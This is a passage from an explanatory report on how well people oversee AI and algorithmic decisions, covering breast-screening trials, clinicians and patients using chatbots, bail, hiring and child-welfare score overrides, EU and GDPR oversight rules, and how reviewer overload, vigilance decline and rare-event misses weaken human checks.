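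The trial also can't separate the effect of sorting the scans from the effect of marking them. It had no group in which the software decided alone, so it can't show complementarity. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) quotes the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who notes that the trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and that its radiologists were fairly experienced. Many Swedish regions have started adopting the method anyway. A British trial, EDITH, is preparing to recruit patients, though the Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* warns that AI will not solve the immediate shortage of radiologists.

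### PRAIM and alerts after the reading

The German PRAIM study was much larger but not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered 461,818 women at 12 sites, where 119 radiologists chose for each scan whether to use a program made by Vara, which employs some of the researchers.

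Two radiologists still read every scan. The program tagged more than half of the scans as normal, and the radiologists could see this tag before reading them. For the most suspicious 1.5%, the program used what Eisemann and colleagues call a safety net. The radiologist first read the scan without help, and the program showed an alert and the suspicious area only if the radiologist called the scan normal.

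Radiologists could choose which software to use, and some read the scans tagged as normal in the AI program, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for difficult scans. This put too many easy scans in the AI group. The researchers corrected for this by giving the most weight to scans that were about equally likely to end up in either group, based on which radiologists read them and whether the program had tagged them as normal.

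| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers, before correction | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers, after correction | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, before correction | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, after correction | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The correction makes the increase in cancers detected larger, and the finding that AI did not increase recalls depends entirely on it. Eisemann and colleagues tested the method in several ways, including on an imaginary intervention that should have had no effect, and found almost no effect. That is reassuring, but unlike randomisation, the correction can't account for differences they didn't know about. Overdiagnosis is also a bigger worry here than in MASAI, because more than half of the extra cancers were in situ, compared with less than a third in MASAI.

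PRAIM's alert records are its best evidence on how people and software work together. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts after calling a scan normal, and changed their minds 1,077 times. This led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or 0.8 per 1,000 women, which would account for most of the estimated gain. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in scans the program had tagged as normal, but they recalled 1,905 women to do so.

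De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, tested software in Aberdeen that showed its results only after two radiologists had finished reading. Among 10,889 women, the software flagged 1,345 whom the radiologists had not recalled. Human reviewers then recalled 55 of them and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 found by routine reading. Most of these reviews took less than 30 seconds, and the most common reason for dismissing a flag was that earlier mammograms looked the same.

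For each extra cancer found, the Aberdeen readers reviewed about 122 flags and the German radiologists saw 11 alerts. The Aberdeen software flagged far more scans, and two people had already cleared them. A late check like this can catch mistakes without influencing the original reading, but it adds work. De Vries and colleagues estimate that combining it with sorting could reduce readings by up to 31%, although they only simulated the sorting.

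### Radiologists who misuse advice

Advice during the reading can work well. In colonoscopy, software marks possible growths on the live video, and the doctor can check a mark at once by looking at that spot. Sánchez describes a trial with 685 patients in which the software raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) from 40% to 55%. But Margondai and colleagues cite a later trial, closer to everyday practice, that found no benefit.

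In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues had professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their assessments. The AI's predictions did not on average, although the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. Confident predictions improved the assessments, but uncertain ones made them worse.

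The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's evidence should multiply those odds by 16. The odds should then be 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A radiologist who multiplies the original odds by only 4 ends up at 50%. The radiologists also double-counted what both they and the AI had seen on the X-ray, an error called correlation neglect. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these errors, a hospital should usually give a case to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist with AI advice.

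Thomas Dratsch and colleagues found the opposite problem in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to sort mammograms into standard categories of suspicion and gave them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
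|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers got most of these scans wrong. The gap between the columns overstates the harm somewhat, since readers would have made some of these mistakes without advice. The suggestions were also wrong unusually often, as in most laboratory experiments.

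The two studies are compatible, because a radiologist may give too little weight to a useful probability on one case and accept a wrong category on another. Correcting either error can make the other worse. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would have helped with many of Agarwal's X-rays, but it would have made their readings much worse on the mammograms for which Dratsch's AI gave the wrong category.

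### Doctors with chatbots

Ethan Goh and colleagues tested open-ended diagnosis in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). They randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through written cases either with their usual references alone or with GPT-4 as well. The score covered the reasoning as well as the final diagnosis. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

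This is partly because the researchers gave GPT-4 the whole case with a carefully written prompt, while the physicians used it however they liked. Written cases also make a chatbot look better than it would in practice, because someone has already examined the patient and decided which facts to include. Still, the physicians gained almost nothing from a tool that could have raised their scores by 16 points.

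Sánchez calls this the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning, but that reflects how the review selected its sources. Later trials have had better results:

- In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues had 92 physicians decide how to manage patients. Those with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher and took about two minutes longer per case. They did about as well as GPT-4 alone.
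- In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Selin Everett and colleagues had 70 clinicians and a chatbot each produce a diagnosis, after which the chatbot set out where the two agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when the chatbot gave its opinion first and 82% when it went second, against 75% with ordinary references. The chatbot alone scored 90%.

Everett and colleagues' system made clinicians compare two complete opinions instead of just giving them access to a chatbot, so they could not miss a diagnosis simply because they had failed to ask about it. The order of the opinions made no significant difference. Neither trial showed complementarity, but doctors did come closer to making full use of the machine's output.

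The best field evidence on chatbots in ordinary clinics comes from a study of software that checks clinicians' decisions after they make them. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Robert Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits to clinics in Nairobi run by Penda Health, which worked with OpenAI on the project. The software analyzed the clinician's notes in the background and interrupted only if it detected a possible serious problem. According to independent physicians who reviewed the records, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The study found no significant improvement in how patients said they felt afterwards.

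Sánchez describes a trial in which a model's mistakes misled physicians even though they had completed a course in AI literacy. However, Margondai and colleagues report that a system of several coordinated models correctly diagnosed 80–85.5% of 304 difficult published cases, on which 21 physicians averaged 20%. The physicians were generalists who could not use search engines or ask colleagues, so the comparison understates what they can do in practice.

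### Patients with chatbots

Members of the public have a harder job than doctors because they don't know which facts matter. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used one of three chatbots, and the rest used whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine.

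| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right kind of care |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a chatbot | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Compared with people using their usual sources | No better | No better |

The transcripts show failures by both people and chatbots. People often left out important details. For example, a patient might mention a headache without saying that it came on suddenly. Chatbots often named a relevant condition along with others, and people then chose the wrong one or forgot the relevant one. A chatbot's score on a medical exam measures neither problem, because the exam question already contains the details and an examiner, not a patient, reads the answer.

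These chatbots are now old, and a newer one may ask better questions, which would help with the missing details. Measuring that requires another test with real users, because Bean and colleagues found that patients simulated by a language model did not predict people's performance well.

### Pooling separate diagnoses

In all these studies, one person decides after seeing the machine's advice. Another approach is to collect separate diagnoses and combine them by a fixed rule. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study that did this with more than 40,000 diagnoses that medical professionals and five language models gave for over 2,100 written cases. The researchers used these existing diagnoses to simulate groups of different sizes.

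Groups of models beat 85% of the individual human diagnosticians on average. But mixed groups did better than groups of only people or only models, and the best results came from combining several people with several models. Adding one model to a group of people helped, and so did adding one person to a group of models. People often knew the answer when the models failed, because people and models tended to make different mistakes.

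The benefit was greatest on open-ended questions. This makes sense because such questions have one right diagnosis and many wrong ones, so people who err independently rarely choose the same wrong answer. Suppose a doctor and a model are each right 60% of the time, their errors are independent, and their wrong answers are spread evenly over 20 diagnoses. They agree on the right answer in 36% of cases and on the same wrong answer in 0.4 × 0.4 / 20, or 0.8%, so when they agree, they are right about 98% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, they would agree on the wrong answer in 16% of cases, so they would be right only 69% of the time when they agreed.

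Showing the model's answer to the doctor first can remove this advantage. For example, two doctors working alone might each diagnose a blood clot in the lung, while a model wrongly suggests pneumonia. If all three answer separately, the vote is two to one for the clot. If the doctors see the model's answer first and one of them changes to pneumonia, the majority is wrong. Pooling also means that doctors don't have to decide how far to trust the model in each case, which the radiologists and physicians in the reader studies did badly.

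No one has yet tested the mixed groups on real patients. In the study, everyone worked from the same text. A clinic would have to pay several doctors to read each case. Health systems sometimes pay for more than one reader, as in double reading, at least when the task takes less than a minute. The models in the study are out of date.

### Why sorting worked better than advising

The best-supported arrangement in medicine is MASAI's, in which an AI risk score determines how much human attention each case gets and a doctor makes the clinical decision. The score could be wrong about many individual women and still be useful, as long as most of the cancers were among the high scores. Radiologists also didn't have to judge for themselves how much to rely on the score, because the programme had set a rule for all of them that a case scoring 10 gets two readers. A physician using a chatbot has to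 make that judgment on every case, usually without knowing how often the chatbot is right about similar patients.

AI marks on mammograms are also easy to check, because each mark directs the radiologist to one spot that they can compare with the last scan. A chatbot's diagnosis is harder to verify because the doctor may have to think through the whole case again. Doctors who have time to do that have less need of the chatbot.

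The evidence that doctors should always form their own opinion first is less certain. The marks in MASAI and the alerts in PRAIM came after the radiologist's own reading, which probably limited automation bias. However, MASAI's radiologists saw the risk score from the start, and in Everett and colleagues' trial it made no clear difference whether the doctor or the AI went first. A proper test would compare showing radiologists the same software's output before, during and after they read real patients' scans.

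The weakness of sorting is that a cancer with a low score loses its second reader. Scores can also shift when equipment changes. The Aberdeen software flagged 14.6% of scans, up from 13.0% in an earlier study at the same site, possibly because of an update to the mammography machines. If a similar shift gave cancers low scores, a hospital might learn about it only from interval cancers, as much as two years later. Random checks, like those on the insurer's automatic payments, could reveal the problem sooner, but the sample would have to be large because cancers are rare among low-scoring scans.

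## Overrides in courts, child welfare and hiring, and the laws that require a human

Courts, public agencies and employers often use scores to predict how people will behave, but leave the decision to a judge, a caseworker or a manager. That person can override the score by deciding against its recommendation. Many laws require this because lawmakers expect the person to catch the machine's mistakes. Records of real decisions show that some people do catch mistakes, but that many overrides make the results worse.

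### Outcomes that nobody sees

The selective labels problem makes overrides hard to evaluate, because a bail judge never learns whether a detained defendant would have come back to court.

Suppose an algorithm ranks ten defendants from 1 (safest) to 10 (riskiest). A judge releases seven of them, but not the seven that the algorithm ranks as safest:

| Defendants | Algorithm's choice | Judge's choice | What happened |
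|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 5 | Release | Release | No trouble |
| 7 | Release | Release | Missed court |
| 3, 6 | Release | Detain | Unknown |
| 8 | Detain | Release | New arrest |
| 9 | Detain | Release | No trouble |
| 10 | Detain | Detain | Unknown |

Two of the judge's seven got into trouble. The algorithm's seven include one who did, plus defendants 3 and 6, whose behaviour nobody could observe. If both would have behaved well, the algorithm's total is one and the judge's overrides did harm, but if both would have got into trouble, the total is three and the overrides helped.

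Defendants 3 and 6 might not have behaved like the released defendants with low ranks, because the judge may have detained them for a good reason that was missing from the algorithm's data, such as a threat to a witness.

The usual remedy is to compare judges who differ in leniency. If a court assigns cases more or less at random, every judge gets a similar mix of defendants. When a judge releases everyone ranked 1 to 7, researchers can therefore see how that whole group behaves, including the people a stricter judge would have detained.

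If no judge is that lenient, researchers can extrapolate. Suppose one judge releases 80% of this group and 10% of those released get into trouble, while another releases 90% and 12% do. A straight line through these two points gives 14% at a release rate of 100%, which estimates the algorithm's result if it released the whole group. Researchers can then compare the algorithm with any judge who releases the same share of all defendants. The shares need to match because a lenient judge may accept more risk without being any worse at predicting it.

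### Bail judges

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used this method on 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The judges received a report with a recommendation and two scores, for the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new arrest. They paid some attention to the recommendations, as release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation changed from release to detain. But they overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

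At the judges' own release rates, the overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than if they had chosen whom to release at random. The 69% estimate is rough, with a plausible range of about 41% to 97%.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. This was probably skill rather than luck, because judges' results in the first half of their cases helped predict their results in the second half. The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and for defendants who looked similar on the factors it used, so the difference seems to come from how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as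 race.

The weaker judges also overreacted to dramatic cases. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants, but misconduct did not detectably fall.

A city that wanted to let only the better judges override the algorithm would struggle to identify them. Most estimates for individual judges are too imprecise, and years of experience, political party and a law degree did not predict performance. Judges who had been police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but that is a poor basis for assessing any one of them.

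Misconduct is a fair measure because the law required these judges to consider only that. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, so a focus on preventing the worst crimes does not explain the weaker judges' worse performance.

Public pressure did not improve the judges' use of the algorithm. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, then soon returned to their usual rate. Misconduct rates changed little.

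### Hiring managers

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, from best to worst. How long workers stayed was very important to the firms, because they paid for weeks of training and the median worker left after 99 days. Workers hired after their firm introduced the test stayed about 25% longer.

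Managers could still hire whomever they liked. The researchers counted an exception for every pair of applicants in which the manager hired the lower-rated one and passed over the higher-rated one, then divided the total by the largest number possible. Suppose three greens and two yellows apply for two jobs. A manager who hires one of each has put one yellow ahead of two greens, which makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellows would put each ahead of three greens, which makes six exceptions, the most possible. The manager who hires one of each therefore has an exception rate of 2/6, or 33%.

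The average rate was 22%. Managers whose rate was one standard deviation higher (about 10 points) hired people who stayed 6% less time, even compared with managers at the same location who had similar applicants.

The firms' records also partly solved the selective labels problem, because some applicants whom a manager passed over got a job there in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed about 12% longer than the reds. Greens passed over for yellows stayed 4% longer than those yellows, a difference that could be due to chance.

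Managers might have been choosing faster workers who would leave sooner, but Hoffman and colleagues found no sign of this in the firms that recorded output per hour. A bigger weakness is that the data don't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after a green one turned down the job appears to have made an exception. The result held when the researchers looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this error is less likely.

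The finding may not apply to jobs that require more skill or teamwork, where an interview could reveal more. These managers also rarely supervised the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from hiring mistakes.

### Sentencing and the leniency shown to young people

People can also override a score to serve a purpose it leaves out. In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges a risk score for people convicted of nonviolent felonies, to help them keep low-risk offenders out of prison and jail. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants on either side of the cutoff for recommending an alternative to prison or jail. Those who just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just missed the cutoff, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

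The score influenced judges, but they still locked up more than half of the people recommended for diversion based on their scores. The policy did not reduce incarceration overall, and there was no robust evidence that it reduced reoffending.

One reason was age. Young people reoffend more often, so the score counted youth against them, whereas judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less culpable. The score made sentences for young defendants harsher relative to those for older ones, but much less so than it would have if judges had always complied:

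| Change for young defendants, relative to older ones | Actual | With full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of incarceration | +4 points | +15 points |
| Length of sentence | +12% | +53% |

Many of these overrides would count as mistakes if preventing crime were the only goal, but a judge who spares a 19-year-old from prison may fully understand the risk and think that the sentence would be unjust. Data on reoffending can show how much crime results from that leniency, but not whether the leniency is justified. In the 2024 version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac estimate that strict compliance would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young defendants.

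The 2019 version found no statewide change in racial disparities, but disparities grew in the courts where the score had the most influence. This was partly because judges there were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards black defendants with the same scores.

### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

The most encouraging evidence comes from a fault in a scoring tool used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016, the county introduced a score from 1 to 20 to help child-welfare hotline workers decide which reports to investigate. If the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home was high enough, the software labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The fault, which the county discovered later, set some of the score's inputs to zero, so workers saw wrong scores in some cases.

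De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers saw. The workers had taken the tool seriously. They investigated 71% of the cases that the correct score would have made mandatory, up from 58% of such cases before the tool arrived. But they followed it less when it was wrong:

| Score the worker saw | Score was too low | Other cases |
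|---|---|---|
| 11 to 15: share investigated | Almost 60% | About 30% |
| 11 to 15: share of investigated families who then got a case opened | Over 50% | 15% |

The second row suggests that the workers were right to worry about these families. But it covers only the families they investigated, so it can't show how many children they missed.

Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except among the very highest scores. They investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory and 57% of those the fault had mislabelled as mandatory, so they resisted the error only partly.

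De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that workers could listen to the caller and look up the county's records, which still held the correct information. The workers had also learned the job before the score existed. Someone who started afterwards might not have developed the same habit of checking.

The comparison assumes the recalculated score is correct, so it shows that people can compensate for a broken tool, but not that they improve on a working one. In a 2022 study of the same tool, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues found that workers also reduced the tool's racial disparity. The gap between investigation rates for Black and white children was 9%, compared with 20% if the algorithm had decided alone.

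### Telling good overrides from bad ones

Having information beyond the score did not ensure good overrides. The weaker bail judges saw the same reports as the better ones but gave too much weight to details that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. The hotline workers could check the score more directly by comparing it with the records behind it.

An organisation can learn which of its overrides work by asking people to record a reason for each one. At the insurer, overrides marked "policy expired" might prove right nine times in ten and those marked "seems suspicious" only twice in ten. The insurer could then add the expiry date to the model and ask for more evidence when someone overrides it on suspicion. It would still need to investigate a random sample of refused claims to find out which refusals were wrong.

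### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These systems include many used in hiring, credit, policing and the courts. The oversight is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing an AI system be able to understand what it can and cannot do, watch for faults, interpret its output correctly and "remain aware" of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or override the output and stop the system. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

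None of this is binding yet. The EU postponed the rules in July 2026, and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), which it has since updated, gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, blames late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

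Some of these duties are easier to check than others. Inspectors can test a stop button by pressing it, but *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that ordinary compliance tests cannot easily establish whether oversight is effective. Awareness of automation bias may not prevent it either. The physicians who took a course in AI literacy, for example, were still misled by a model. A better test would be to insert known errors into reviewers' work and count how many they catch.

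### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

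European data protection authorities say in their guidance that organisations can't avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee sign off on whatever the computer recommends. The guidance requires meaningful involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The case involved SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general explanation but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time.

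The judgment closed a gap that would have let the lender say that a person made the decision and the agency say that it made none. The ruling also means that having an employee at the end of the process isn't enough to avoid Article 22 if that employee nearly always follows the score.

This gives organisations an incentive to point to how often their staff override the score as proof that the staff are really deciding. But a high override rate shows only that people are using their discretion, not that they are using it well. The bail judges often overrode their scores, and most of the judges made the results worse by doing so.

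### Whether oversight rules make people safer

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), reviewed 41 such policies and argued that they can do harm. His argument has two steps:

1. The evidence suggests that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask of them, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong.
2. The policies therefore make faulty or controversial tools look acceptable without making them safe. An agency can answer any objection by saying that a human makes the final decision.

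*EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a similar complaint that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea."

The bail and hiring studies support Green's first step, but the hotline workers are a counterexample, so that step is too strong as a general rule. His second step needs only the weaker premise that nobody has checked whether oversight works in the case at hand, which is probably true of most agencies.

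Green would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight, and then to submit both justifications for public review. This seems sensible, but the evidence would be hard to get in advance. The bail study needed more than three years of records from 62 judges, all of whom were already using the algorithm. An agency would have to start with an experiment or a small pilot.

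Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price describe a related error, which they call the "MABA-MABA trap", in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). The name comes from "men are better at, machines are better at", a nickname for lists like the one Fitts published in 1951. Lawmakers fall into the trap when they assume that adding a person to a machine will combine the strengths of both. It can also combine their weaknesses. For example, a reviewer may be too slow to keep up with the software and too trusting to catch its errors, so the agency's decisions take longer and are no more accurate.

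They recommend that lawmakers first decide what role the person should play. They identify nine, including correcting errors, explaining the decision, treating people with respect, taking responsibility and slowing the process down. These roles need different arrangements. Someone whose job is to slow down deportations should not have a daily quota, and someone who has to explain refusals needs to be told the reasons for them, not just given a stop button.

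### Who takes the blame

Requiring a human can also shift blame onto someone who had little control. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. After a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company.

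The prospect of blame also affects decisions. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than locking up someone who would not have reoffended. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation, and found that recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. One explanation is that judges expected less blame for a release that went wrong if the recommendation had supported it.

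If that is right, agreeing with the machine is safer for the person's career even when the machine is wrong. An agency that wants staff to override the tool when they think it is wrong would have to protect those who give a good reason for an override that turns out badly. It would also have to hold someone responsible for choosing the tool.

### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

Some defenders of human decisions would keep a person involved even if that did not make the results more accurate. One reason they give is dignity, because someone who may lose their freedom or their children has a claim to be heard by a person who understands what that means. Another is accountability, since voters can remove an elected judge and a court can question an official under oath.

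Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) that people also need a way to contest decisions. A model can use only the kinds of facts its designers included. If a borrower is refused a loan because of missed payments that were due to a bank's error, they need to explain this to someone who can check the story and reverse the refusal.

These are good reasons, but a defendant's right to a human decision can harm other people if judges' overrides lead to more crime or to the detention of harmless people. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq doubts that such a right is justified and suggests that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision may serve people better.

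Having a human decide does not guarantee these benefits. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges generally decided from the written report before the hearing. The defendant then appeared by video for less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked no questions. This procedure satisfies a rule that a human must decide, but it gives the defendant little dignity and almost no chance to object. Defendants might be better off with fast automated release in easy cases and, whenever the algorithm recommends detention, a proper hearing with a lawyer and a judge who listens.

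## What happens when reviewers have too much to check

A reviewer with the authority and good reasons to overrule a machine can still let its mistakes through because there is too much to check. The reviewer may not have time to examine each item. People also become less alert the longer they watch for something, and they tend to miss things that rarely occur, even when they are fresh and have unlimited time. Rest does little for a reviewer who has too many items or almost never sees a bad one, although all three problems are commonly called "fatigue".

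### More items than time

Suppose an insurer's software sends 2,000 claims a day for review and a proper check takes 90 seconds. That is 50 hours of work. One handler working eight hours can check 320 claims properly or give all 2,000 about 14 seconds each. Suppose also that 20 of the claims are fraudulent, that a proper check catches 90% of the frauds it covers, and that a 14-second glance catches 20%:

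| What the handler does | Frauds among the claims covered | Frauds caught |
|---|---|---|
| Glances at all 2,000 | 20 | 4 |
| Properly checks 320 chosen at random | About 3 | About 3 |
| Properly checks the 320 that a model rates riskiest | 15 | 13 or 14 |

Checking fewer claims more carefully helps only if the reviewer has some way of knowing which ones to check. A reviewer who carefully checks a random selection does slightly worse than one who glances at every claim.

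AI agents make the shortage of time worse because they can propose actions faster than anyone can read them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical safeguards. With the first, the user gets five approval requests and reads each one. With the second, the user gets hundreds, is approving out of habit by the three-hundredth, and lets a harmful action late in the series through. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) examine failures that include oversight becoming overloaded faster than people can intervene.

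### Less alert as time passes

During the Second World War, radar operators on British aircraft missed more German submarines the longer they watched their screens, even though they were well trained and motivated. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying the problem in 1943. He built a clock-like device whose pointer moved one small step about every second and occasionally made a double step. Participants watched it for two hours and reported the double steps.

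Observers' detection accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. In later experiments, at least half of the eventual loss came within 15 minutes. Researchers call this decline the vigilance decrement.

*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reports that Mackworth could reduce or remove the decline in vigilance by interrupting people with a telephone call, giving them a half-hour break or telling them how well they were doing. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect, which is discouraging for organisations that rely mainly on reminders to stay alert.

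Psychologists still disagree about what declines. There are three main possibilities, and each leaves a different trace in the reviewer's record:

- The reviewer wants stronger evidence before raising an alarm, and so reports fewer real problems and fewer false ones.
- The reviewer becomes worse at telling problems from normal items, and so misses more problems without raising fewer false alarms.
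- The reviewer stops looking for a while, and reports nothing at all.

Of two experiments published in 1963, one found only greater caution and the other found a real loss of ability. The three explanations are hard to tell apart because most people raise few false alarms to begin with, so the number can't fall much. A 2021 experiment found evidence of all three.

Reviewers may become more cautious about reporting problems through learning as well as tiredness. People seem to start by expecting more signals than there are, then lower their expectations when few appear. An analysis of 30 published studies supported this explanation. If it is right, a claims handler who has seen nothing wrong all morning will need more evidence to flag a claim in the afternoon, even if they aren't tired.

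Most of this research used signals that lasted only a moment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a scan stays on the screen until the reader moves on. The same is true of a claim or a proposed command. Reviewers who look away briefly won't miss the item, but they can still move on before they have checked it properly.

### Missing what is rare

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 experiment in which Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for target objects in pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Nobody hurried them, but people who seldom find anything learn to stop searching earlier. They may also want more evidence before they call something a target. *Comparing Breast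 Screening Protocols* adds a simpler explanation, that people start pressing the "nothing here" button out of habit.

Players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

Professionals are affected too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists. They spread the mammograms over nine months, which kept cancer to only about 1% of the scans the radiologists read. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in one session.

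| | Normal work, about 1% with cancer | Test session, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy scans flagged | 20% | 27% |

All six readers in the test session found the same seven of the 15 cancers that radiologists had missed in the clinic, so those tumours were visible enough to find. The difference in results for healthy scans could be due to chance. Besides the share of cancers, the settings also differed because the radiologists knew they were in a study during the test session. However, Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the radiologists believed the patients were real.

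As a machine improves, human review of its output can become harder to justify. Suppose a program makes 500 mistakes in 10,000 items and a reviewer catches 90% of them. A new version makes only 10, and the reviewer catches 70% because mistakes are now so rare. Only 3 mistakes get through instead of 50, but at 90 seconds an item, the reviewer now catches one about every 36 hours instead of every 33 minutes. An employer may reasonably conclude that the reviewer's time would do more good elsewhere, unless the remaining mistakes are very serious.

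### Alerts that doctors dismiss

Prescribing software interrupts doctors to warn them about allergies, duplicate drugs and dangerous combinations. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed the research and found that clinicians dismissed between 49% and 96% of these warnings.

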